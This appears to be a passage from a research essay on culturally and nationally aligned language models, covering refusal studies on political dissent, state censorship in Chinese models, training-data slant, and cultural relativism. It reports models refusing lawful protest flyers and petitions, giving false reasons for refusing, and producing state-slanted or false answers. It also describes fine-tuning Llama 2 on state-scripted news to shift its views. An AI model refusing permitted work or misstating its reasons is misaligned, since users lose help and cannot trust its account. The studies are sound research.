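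Other results fit this pattern. SEA-LION's good scores are on language tests. Neither Jais nor the Polish and Chinese models that Czolgowski and Iyasele tested matched the values of their home populations better than other models did. The Chinese model may match China poorly because its developer tuned it to official limits instead of public opinion, but one model can't establish the cause. Size and money may explain as much as nationality, since national models are often small and their developers can't spend as much as the largest companies. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that the leading Russian models rank well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards, although those rankings measure general ability more than values.

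The case for a national model is therefore strongest for languages with few speakers or little text, where the large companies do worst. The weakest reason to build one is the assumption that a domestic model will reflect the views of the country's people.

Chae and colleagues argue that if governments act on the untested claim that national models are a better fit, they may underrate other qualities that users need, such as protection from harmful answers. The Chinese standards do test for discrimination and unreliable answers alongside political content. Kuteynikov and Popovets judge that Russia's law does less to manage the risks of AI than to support and control the companies that develop it. A model could qualify for the Russian register because of its answers about the family and still give the daughter in Kazan dangerous advice about her father's medicines.

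## How do models treat political dissent in different countries?

A model's values affect dissenters when they ask it for a protest flyer or for the story of a jailed journalist. Researchers have mainly measured this by counting how often models refuse such requests about different countries, or by comparing how favorably models describe a government in different languages.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as the subset of refusals that suppress politically sensitive content. Researchers can't tell from a refusal alone why the model refused, so they need other evidence to decide whether it counts as censorship.

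Three causes are plausible, alone or in combination, and each predicts a different pattern. If a state instructs its companies, refusals should concentrate on the topics it censors, appear mostly in models from that country, and occur even when a model has the information to answer. If state control of the media has skewed the training text, models from any country should describe that government more favorably in the language of the country it governs. If companies train their models to avoid whatever looks risky, refusals should extend to questions about governments that have no power over the company.

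### Asking for a protest flyer from Australia

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers more countries than the other refusal tests. The Board is a group of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the research, which tested a Meta model among others.

In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. They varied each request to cover ten countries and four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or don't enforce them. The researchers sent each version five times, in English, from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and collected 13,524 answers. They counted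 a flyer with no criticism as a refusal.

Two of the requests asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27, because there were only ten countries.

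The average also conceals large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for eight of them.

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

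Google made both the model that refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and one that refused none, so a company can avoid the problem. Companies have since replaced several of these models, and their successors may refuse at different rates.

The reasons models gave for refusing were often wrong, which could mislead users about why they got no flyer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers about Xi Jinping, sometimes with the explanation that it makes no such material about any political leader, but it produced all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused a user in Australia.

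The Oversight Board leaves the cause open. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, thinks that poor checking by companies may explain many of the effects better than deliberate censorship. Several findings are consistent with over-caution. Models refused to write flyers, which people can use to organise, more often than limericks. When they advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten although it protects free speech, so the models seem to react to how contentious a place is and not only to its laws. Skewed training text could also contribute, because a model may have learned to associate certain rulers with legal danger.

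The models refused to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive countries. When they did give one, they were more likely to recommend supporting the government in permissive countries than in restrictive ones.

### The same petition in a different city

Requests for a flyer against the Thai king and one against the British king differ in more than the two countries' speech laws. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed most of these other differences. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between versions.

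Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China, 24% of those about a democracy and 28% of those about an invented place. Four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none about the democracy. General caution can't explain either gap, because a generally cautious model would refuse the same petition wherever it was set.

The most likely explanation for the American models' behaviour is caution specific to China. They refused 15% of the requests to organise people but only 0.5% of the requests to express an opinion, and people who organise protests in China run serious risks. The Chinese government has little direct power over these companies, and it has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. But the study can't rule out skewed training text, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

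### Models built under Chinese rules

The evidence of state instruction is strongest for Chinese models, whose developers must pass the government's political tests before launch. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

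In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8%.

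Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the Chinese models' higher refusal rates. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. If Chinese models refused more because their developers had less money or served different customers, the gap should have been similarly large on those topics. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have answered far more freely in English.

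The timing is also consistent with an effect of regulation, since the version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested predates the 2023 regulations and refused least of the four Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

*Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article whose writers also worked on Freedom House's report on internet freedom, describes an experiment by Gazzetta, a research lab that studies the media. The article reports that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than Gemini and ChatGPT did, but suppressed it more aggressively. Gaps in the training text can't explain why a model withholds information it has.

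Chinese models' refusals also resemble Chinese censorship of social media. Earlier research found that censors leave much criticism of the government online but remove posts that could mobilise people. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. The models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government.

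But the models are less selective than the censors. They refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without mobilising anyone. Three of the four models could tell criticism from organising: when asked to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, they correctly labelled them as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. China's launch tests reward this kind of caution, so state instruction and corporate caution may be parts of the same cause here.

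The study by Liu and colleagues provides only weak evidence that Chinese models are stricter than American ones specifically on politics. Using political and non-political requests of similar severity, they found that the gap between the two groups was 18 points larger for political requests. But dividing the eight models into two groups at random would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

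### Official positions on other countries

When CEIAS asked Chinese models for information about foreign politics, it found them less open than the petition experiment might suggest. In April 2026 its researcher put 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far Chinese official content displaced the country in question.

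When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Questions about food and geography usually got normal answers, while questions about human rights, opposition or protests often did not. This pattern held regardless of how friendly a country was toward China.

On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese content substantially displaced the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Mandarin. The rate rose from 35% in English to 75% in Mandarin for DeepSeek and from 8% to 62% for GLM, while Qwen's was about 14% in both languages. But Qwen did the worst of the four models in English when asked about other countries' policies on Taiwan, failing 86% of the time.

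CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's rules, which require companies to show that their models keep to approved answers on sensitive subjects. This is convincing for Taiwan, where all four models did badly and Chinese law is explicit about national unity. Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed, because the models behaved very differently even though all four companies face the same rules. The jump in Mandarin could come from state media in the training text, or from companies doing most of their political training in Chinese.

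The numbers are also rough, because the researcher asked each question only once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, which may add their own instructions.

### Kinder answers in Chinese

American models show a subtler effect. They tend to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and skewed training text is the best-supported cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked models the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in both languages. Another model judged which answer was more favourable to China's government. It chose the Chinese-language answer 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no difference. Nine human raters, who compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which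 was which, chose the Chinese-language one 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

These figures compare two answers and don't measure how favourable either one is. An answer in Chinese could criticise the government and still be the milder of the two.

The researchers then looked for the source in a large public collection of web text that developers use for training. In it, 3.1 million Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or promoted. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but almost 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the material.

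To test whether news scripted by the Chinese state changes a model's answers, researchers further trained Llama 2, an open Meta model with little Chinese in its original training data, on such articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave answers more favourable to China than the original model's almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but smaller effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is not an autocracy, while the original model had answered that it is.

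The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their local language, models tended to describe governments in countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This result is only a correlation.

The experiment makes a causal link plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows what the commercial models were trained on. The tested versions are old, though Waight and colleagues report replicating the main comparisons with newer ones. In an August Fortune report, *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that neither this study nor the Oversight Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

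### National models in other restrictive states

There is little measurement of how models treat dissent outside China, but there are reasons for concern. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, warns that governments may build censorship into the national models they fund. In early 2025, Thailand's science agency released Pathumma, a model meant to "understand Thai context and culture". Thai law severely restricts criticism of the monarchy, and Just Security's contributors expect companies under government pressure to build these restrictions into their models, though they report no tests of Pathumma's answers. They also acknowledge that many governments have good reasons to invest in AI, including local benefits and control over sensitive data.

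A national model's slant matters more if people can't reach another model. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's latest survey of internet freedom, describes Russia's register of approved services that internet providers should keep available during shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messaging app. If a government added a national model to such a list, it could become the only model available during a shutdown, when people might be trying to find out about a protest.

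### Are alignment methods tools for censors?

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally building tools for censorship. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend, and the methods don't determine whose intentions it follows. A developer can filter facts out of the training text, which removes them most thoroughly but takes a lot of resources. A developer can also reward approved opinions in post-training. Hidden instructions and output filters take the fewest resources, and a developer can change them in minutes.

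Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Private owners can also change a model's political answers. After Elon Musk publicly objected to some of Grok's answers, changes to its hidden instructions apparently shifted its politics, and some of those changes also led it to praise Hitler.

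One reply is that every post-training method can serve many ends. The training that makes a model withhold a bomb recipe can also make it withhold the history of a massacre. The reward method that taught a model Iraqi family norms would teach it party doctrine if someone replaced the list of norms. On this view, the danger comes from whoever chooses the target, so the risk of misuse is no reason to stop improving the methods. Ball and Hackemann accept most of this. They call the methods "purpose-agnostic" and oppose halting alignment research because unaligned models could also do serious harm. They want researchers to admit the risk, outsiders to audit models for suppressed information, and users to have several competing models.

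It remains disputed how much censors would gain from better alignment methods. A government can already ban foreign models, as China has done, and crude methods have been enough to make Chinese models refuse many requests. But crude censorship is easier to notice. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A more precisely trained model would give the advice and omit only what the censor wanted omitted, so users would have less reason to suspect censorship. No study has measured whether this is happening.

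### From a model's answers to its users

None of these studies measures how models' answers affect what readers believe or do. A user who gets a refusal may ask another model or use a search engine. One who gets a complete but slanted answer has no cue to look further, so slanted answers could matter more than refusals, even though they seem milder. Pan and Xu suggest that people who already know about a censored event lose little, while those asking out of curiosity lose the most. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it on users.

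The tests also differ from ordinary use. The Oversight Board tested the models through programming interfaces and switched off the hosts' extra safety filters, so a phone app might refuse more often. In manual trials, Pan and Xu found that some Chinese services delete whole conversations or act against a user's account, which their main test could not record. Waight and colleagues came closest to ordinary use. They repeated their comparison with questions people had asked online and got similar results.

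The tests also leave out the people with the most at stake. The Oversight Board asked about Thailand in English from Australia. It did not test how the same models respond to a Thai user who asks in Thai from Bangkok, where companies may apply local law and she could go to prison for handing out the flyer.

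## Does cultural alignment rest on cultural relativism?

When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for following Iraqi norms, the model advised a user that paying for an estranged relative's care would be responsible because family is very important in Iraqi culture. This advice bases what the user should do on what Iraqis value. That is justified if the norms of a person's culture determine what is right for her, but otherwise the advice needs some other support.

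Written out, the argument for matching a model to its user's culture is:

1. Values differ from one culture to another (moral diversity).
2. The norms of a person's culture determine what is right for her (cultural relativism).
3. A model that gives moral advice should tell people what is right for them.
4. So a model should give each user advice that matches the norms of her culture.

The conclusion follows from cultural relativism and the premise about advice. Moral diversity only explains why that conclusion would lead to different models in different countries, since one model would suit everybody if all cultures agreed. Yet nearly all the survey evidence concerns moral diversity. The premise about advice is also disputable, because a model could help a user think through a question without giving a verdict.

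### What surveys support

Surveys show that far more Georgians than Dutch people think adult children owe their parents long-term care, but this doesn't show that either group is right. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that studying what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. People are often mistaken about facts. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites research in which the typical respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, but nobody would conclude that the share is actually lower for people in those countries.

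A relativist can reply that health records settle the question about vaccination, while nothing comparable settles a question about duty. This is a serious reply, but it adds a claim that surveys don't test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised in 2026), most arguments for relativism combine moral diversity with the claim that reasoning cannot always resolve fundamental moral disagreements. Surveys record each person's answer once, so they don't show whether Georgians and Dutch people would still disagree as much if they had the same facts about care homes and a month to argue. Some of the gap might close.

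The claim that societies differ morally comes in stronger and weaker versions. Philosophers usually mean a strong one, that moral disagreements between societies are deep and matter much more than the agreements. Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries mostly rank the same values highly is evidence against that version. But people who rank loyalty equally highly can still disagree about what it requires, so the finding doesn't rule out the disagreement over care.

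### Relativism at its strongest

Most Europeans of the colonial period thought their own morality superior to everyone else's. In the early twentieth century, the anthropologist Franz Boas and several of his students in the United States attacked this view. *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (Benedict, 1934), by one of those students, describes people whom one society honoured and another would have called ill. Among the Shasta of California, women who fell into trances became healers and advisers with great authority, while in Benedict's America even a mild mystic seemed abnormal. On Dobu, an island in Melanesia, people feared poisoning so much that no woman left her cooking pot untended, and they thought one cheerful man who liked to work and help others was crazy.

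Benedict concluded that each culture develops some kinds of human behaviour and calls them normal, and later extended this to morality, which she called "a convenient term for socially approved habits". The examples are powerful because they suggest that our moral certainty comes from our upbringing, and that we would feel just as certain of different things if we had grown up on Dobu. That is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't show that suspicion was right for the Dobuans unless "right" simply means "approved", which Benedict's definition assumes.

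Benedict also compared cultures to defend people whom American society rejected. She argued that the troubles of homosexual people came from the conflicts their society forced on them, since they had done well wherever a society gave them an honourable place. But this argument criticises a culture for the harm its norms do, and that standard doesn't come from the culture's approved habits if those habits include hostility to homosexual people.

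Another of Boas's students, Melville Herskovits, brought relativism into politics. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) responded to the United Nations' plan for a universal declaration. It appeared under the name of the association's executive board, but the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity. Herskovits laid down three principles:

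- Individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures.
- Nobody has discovered a scientific way to rank cultures.
- Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's beliefs cannot apply fully to all of humanity.

Herskovits was writing while European empires still ruled much of the world. Colonial governments had called other cultures inferior to justify exploiting them economically and denying millions of people control of their own affairs. *Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a Pomona College handout, separates three arguments in the statement. The first is that freedom is valuable everywhere and that people achieve it best when outsiders leave them alone. The second is that Europeans had done so much harm that any barrier against them was worth having. The third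 is that each culture has its own moral standards and should define its members' rights accordingly. Only the third is relativist. Someone who believes in universal moral truths can accept the first two, which account for much of the statement's persuasive force.

Philosophers have since developed more careful versions of relativism. Gilbert Harman argues that telling someone she ought to do something implies that she has a reason that could move her to do it. In his view, being rational isn't enough to give her such a reason, so she probably has one only if she has tacitly agreed with others to live by certain rules. An "ought" therefore applies only among people who share an agreement. Many philosophers reject his starting point because they think a duty can bind a person who has no wish to fulfil it.

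David Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006) defends a more moderate relativism. Wong argues that moralities exist to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives. Several sets of norms can do this, so no single one is the true morality, but some do it too badly to be adequate. Wong also notes that many people who put independence above loyalty understand why a reasonable person would do the opposite.

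David Velleman explains moral diversity differently. He argues that communities construct different kinds of action, so their members may not be disagreeing about the same thing. In one town, "moving Father into a home" might be an ordinary thing families do. In another, the only available description might be "abandoning him". If so, daughters from the two towns who answer a survey differently aren't contradicting each other, and nobody can rank their answers from a neutral position.

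None of these versions of relativism defines the relevant group by country. On Harman's view, a Georgian woman who never accepted the agreement about caring for parents is not bound by it, no matter how many of her neighbours are. Wong's view would rule out some national norms altogether.

Cultural alignment also needs agent relativism, on which the standards of the person being judged apply, because the model has to use the user's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that appraiser relativism, on which the standards of the person judging apply, is more common. On that view, an American developer who thinks the Georgian daughter has no duty can correctly say so by American standards, and has no reason to build a model that gives a different answer.

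### Objections and replies

If a culture's norms determine what is right, anyone who opposes them is wrong until most people change their minds. An American abolitionist in 1800 would have been mistaken about slavery in every state that accepted it. Relativists can answer that reformers usually appeal to values their culture already has. Abolitionists, for example, quoted the Declaration of Independence's promise of equality against slavery, and Herskovits noted that slave-owners had helped write the Declaration. The 1947 statement applies the same idea to oppressive governments, proposing that people call on "underlying cultural values" to restrain them.

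This reply works only where a suitable value exists, and the kind man on Dobu apparently had none to appeal to. Someone must also decide that equality is the underlying value and slavery the departure from it, and an outsider who does so is using her own moral judgement. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* cites this passage to show how hard the statement's position is to maintain. The anthropologists' association eventually gave up that position. In its 1999 declaration on human rights, it accepted a responsibility to protest when a culture denies its own members the full realisation of their humanity.

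Accepting the reply would also change what cultural alignment requires. A model aligned with American culture in 1800 would have had to include the case against slavery that Americans were making based on their own principles, which a model tuned to majority opinion would have left out.

People also belong to several cultures at once. The Georgian daughter who lives in Amsterdam may be a Muslim, a nurse and a member of a family with its own habits. If each group's norms determine what is right for her, and the groups disagree about whether she must take her father in, she both has and lacks that duty. Vogt (2025), in *AI and Value Alignment*, makes the related objection that aligning a model with whatever outlook its user holds "amounts to relativism", which she takes to mean that all views are true, even contradictory ones.

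Careful relativists avoid the contradiction by saying that the duty exists relative to one culture but not the other. But the daughter still needs to know which culture counts when she decides what to do. The most natural answer is the culture she identifies with. In that case, her own choice determines whether she has the duty, which under relativism was supposed to depend on her culture, and a model would have to ask her instead of looking up her country.

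A survey average may not be a norm, because a norm is something people hold one another to, and a survey only records what individuals tell an interviewer. If a norm were whatever most people believe, a daughter's duty would disappear when support for it fell from 51% to 49%.

Kazeev and Phan show how easily different kinds of evidence can be confused. As an example of preferences that an AI should not copy, they cite World Values Survey data from Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, where about nine in ten respondents said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. But respondents who call the practice common may hate it. Kazeev and Phan also report that fewer than half of Iraqis and Lebanese answered that taking a bribe is "never justifiable". That figure excludes people who chose the next-strictest answer on the survey's ten-point scale, though they hardly approve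 of bribery. The first question measures how common a practice is and the second measures private opinion, but relativism depends on a society's public rules.

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that a culture has no single moral code for an observer to write down, because its members disagree about what their own traditions require. An anthropologist who reports "the" norm takes sides by choosing whom to believe. Relativists could define a culture's norms as the ones its members would endorse after discussion. That might make relativism defensible, but no survey in this field measures what people would endorse after discussion, and nobody knows whether they would agree.

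Many people accept relativism because it seems to require tolerance. They reason that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", so it is wrong for any society to interfere with another. Bernard Williams called this view "the anthropologist's heresy" in *Morality* (1972). It is inconsistent, because the "wrong" in the conclusion applies to every society, but the premise allows only judgments relative to a given society.

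Herskovits wrote that European and American traditions had turned cultural difference into "a summons to action". If those traditions set the moral standard for Europeans, a relativist has no basis for condemning European colonialism. Likewise, if the culture of an American AI company approves of spreading American values, a relativist can't say the company is wrong to do so. Anyone who objects needs at least one moral principle that applies to the company regardless of what its culture approves.

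Relativists can still value tolerance as part of their own morality, and ask others to share it. Wong went further in *Moral Relativity* (1984), arguing for tolerance by combining relativism with the principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them. Relativism matters to this argument because it implies that some justifications will never succeed across cultures. But the duty not to interfere comes from the added principle, which binds only those who accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers think that tolerance does not follow from relativism.

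### Positions that look like relativism

Several other views also imply, or seem to imply, that no single set of moral truths applies to everyone, but they would lead a developer to act differently.

| View | Does a Georgian daughter owe her father care? | What follows for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relativism | Yes, if her culture requires it | Match her culture |
| Appraiser relativism | It depends on the standards of whoever is judging | No reason to match her culture |
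| Moral scepticism | Nobody is justified in saying | Avoid confident verdicts |
| Error theory | No, because all moral judgements are false | Don't claim that she does |
| Expressivism | An answer expresses an attitude and does not report a fact | Nothing directly |
| Realism with principles that respond to circumstances | It depends on his needs and the care available | Learn the circumstances |

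Moral scepticism is the view that people are never justified in accepting or rejecting moral judgements. It might persuade a developer to stop a model from lecturing Georgians, but it also implies that the Georgian majority isn't justified in its own moral judgements. Under error theory, a model that told a Georgian daughter she had a moral duty would be telling her something false. An expressivist can disapprove of another culture's practices without contradiction, so expressivism doesn't require her to defer to them.

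The last row is the one people most often mistake for relativism. Suppose everyone everywhere ought to make sure that a parent who can't live alone gets decent care. Where there are few care homes, a daughter might have to take her father in. Where public care is good, another daughter might meet the same obligation by finding her father a place in a home and visiting often. The same principle applies to both daughters, though they should do different things.

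Local norms can matter on this view too, because other people's expectations are among the relevant circumstances. If a Georgian father reasonably relied on his daughter and saved nothing for a care home, a universal principle about not letting down people who depend on us could give her a stronger duty than a Dutch daughter has. That would justify a "because" like the one in the Iraqi answer. But her duty depends on what this father expected and what happened between them. The user in that test asked about people who had cut off their families, and in those cases such expectations may no longer be reasonable.

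### What the arguments about AI assume

Few papers on cultural alignment defend relativism, and those that mention it often make arguments that don't depend on it. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) comes closest to endorsing it explicitly. It cites Herskovits for the "fundamental premise" of cultural relativism, that context determines values and that values are not universal. Alongside this premise, it gives descriptive evidence that people from different cultures want different things from AI, and that the same person's values show up differently in different settings.

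Their experiment is also descriptive. They told GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between its answers and the country's real answers was 0.58 to 0.66 when it only picked an option, 0.63 to 0.71 when it reasoned first, and 0.62 to 0.70 when it wrote something longer, such as a blog post or a reply to a radio host. The last range excludes the 29% to 40% of texts that took no clear side. The differences are modest, and the margins of error overlap in every country.

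Bravansky and colleagues conclude that developers should find out which values matter for each use of AI instead of relying on fixed survey data. Different values may matter for a therapist's assistant and a translation tool. This proposal does not depend on whether a culture's values are right for its members, so removing the reference to Herskovits would not weaken it.

Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues against moral absolutism, the opposite of relativism. Colonial powers changed the values of the peoples they ruled, and Varshney argues that AI companies repeat this when they treat Western ethics as universally correct. Varshney objects that these companies keep their models closed, so communities can't retrain them, and that they write values as general commands such as "be harmless", although many traditions teach morality through stories, ritual and art. Varshney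 proposes open models with small, cheap add-ons that communities train on their own values, and a controller that chooses among the add-ons to suit the situation.

The proposal draws on a distinction in Hindu thought. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers conduct that is good for everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier may believe in not harming others and still kill in battle, and a doctor who values truth may lie to protect a patient from shock. Much of this is close to realism with principles that respond to circumstances. Varshney goes further by allowing that some particular duties are unrelated to the common ones. But these duties depend on a person's skill, family and position, so nationality has no special role in them.

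Varshney's requirement that values "should not be assumed universal" doesn't deny that some are. The objection to colonialism seems to depend on a universal value, that domination is wrong even if the colonisers' own culture approved of it. Varshney considers the worry that his approach leads to too much relativism, but replies only that dismantling such paternalistic arguments is part of decolonisation. This leaves unclear what a developer should do when a community wants an add-on that degrades some of its members.

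People dispute what "the community's values" are even within the tradition that Varshney holds up as a model, much as Moody-Adams would predict. Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and mentions the critical readings of Hindu scripture by B. R. Ambedkar, who campaigned for their rights. Varshney also objects to Hindu nationalists using decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim violence.

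Gabriel's argument doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. In practice, he writes, developers can align AI only with beliefs about value, and there can be good reasons to do so even if there are no moral facts. Shared values help members of a community cooperate and settle conflicts. Even someone who discovered the true morality couldn't count on convincing everyone else through evidence and argument, so building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree. Developers should therefore, he argues, look for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair. He suggests three sources: principles that different traditions already share for their own reasons, principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, and democratic votes.

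This gives some support to national adaptation. Gabriel finds it appealing to align an AI system with the principles of justice that its society endorses, provided those principles have the right kind of support. But he rejects "a naive form of cultural relativism" under which any such principles would be acceptable, or whoever governs a territory could decide how its people use AI. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. A relativist of the kind cultural alignment needs can't say that a whole society was wrong by its own standards merely because later generations disagree.

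A relativist could answer that fairness is also a local value, because Gabriel's approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which some cultures reject. This criticism is fair, but it also weakens the relativist's own position, because objections to imposing values on others usually rely on the same conviction.

Kazeev and Phan go furthest in limiting what culture may decide. They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law that no adaptation may go below. Above that floor, a model should adapt its language and manners freely, and should also adapt to what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, such as individualism against collectivism, where neither side is plainly correct. They count care for ageing parents among these tradeoffs, and call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age "incompetent, not principled".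 For such questions they recommend that a model present the range of reasonable views. So they want the model to consider Georgian custom because this makes its advice better, not because custom settles the daughter's duty.

They expect the objection that their floor is itself a product of Western culture, and they partly concede it. They reply that each item can be checked against something other than public opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and the rule of law against whether officials apply rules predictably. Attitudes to gender roles have no such check, they argue, so developers can only derive them by adding up people's opinions.

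That defence is hard to reconcile with some of the paper's own examples. Kazeev and Phan want models to reject several views that majorities hold in some countries, including hostility to gay people and support for caste segregation. Rejecting the beating of children is a matter of competence, because evidence about children's health can count against it. But hostility to gay people is a moral attitude, and by their own test an attitude without an outside check belongs among the legitimate tradeoffs. Respect for law doesn't help, since 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts. They do say that the rule of law means predictable rules rather than obedience to every statute, but predictable rules can be cruel. To exclude these views, they need a further moral principle, such as equal respect for persons, of the kind a human-rights floor would state openly. They would have to defend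 that principle as true or fair.

### Which practices need relativism

Most of what developers call cultural alignment does not depend on cultural relativism, so a moral realist or a sceptic could build it as well as a relativist. A model needs accurate data to report what Georgians think. It is describing a user's circumstances when it lists the services available in Tbilisi, or warns a daughter that her brothers will probably expect her to take their father in.

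Other practices rest on moral uncertainty. A developer who isn't sure what children owe their parents has good reason to make a model present several views, say how widely people hold them and avoid a verdict. This uncertainty isn't a reason to favour the local majority, though, because if the opinions of millions of Georgians are evidence about what is right, so are the opinions of millions of Dutch people. A developer might still use local norms as a starting assumption about what a user probably wants, as long as the user can easily correct it and her own words override it.

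Tolerance and the fear of imposing values support letting communities adjust a model themselves, as Varshney proposes, and count against a company shipping one moral outlook worldwide. They don't support replacing that outlook with another that the user may not share. If it is wrong to press Californian views on a Georgian woman because she doesn't accept them, it is also wrong to press her neighbours' views on her if she doesn't accept those. There might be an exception if her country has some authority to decide for her, but that would rest on a people's right to govern itself, not on relativism.

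A model that treats the national norm as the correct answer for a person because she belongs to that nation requires cultural relativism as a justification. The reward that Zhao and colleagues used comes close to building in this assumption, since the user's own view did not affect the score. Training a model to match the majority requires the same assumption if the developer offers the result as moral advice, but not if the purpose is to simulate a survey.

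The role of relativism is clearest when a user disagrees with her culture's prevailing view. If a Georgian woman writes that she has thought about it and doesn't believe she owes her father a place in her home, a model aligned with Georgian values on grounds of doubt or tolerance can help her arrange his care and tell her how her family may react. But if a model tells her she is wrong and gives Georgian opinion as its only reason, its answer is justified only if cultural relativism is true.

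## Does it rest on a people's right to govern itself?

A Georgian official might doubt that daughters have a duty to take in their fathers and still object to an American company having the authority to decide what Georgians hear on the subject. In *National Self-Determination*, the philosophers Margalit and Raz (1990) explain that a group's right to self-determination concerns "who is to decide?", not which decision would be best. Others must respect the group's decision even if it is a bad one.

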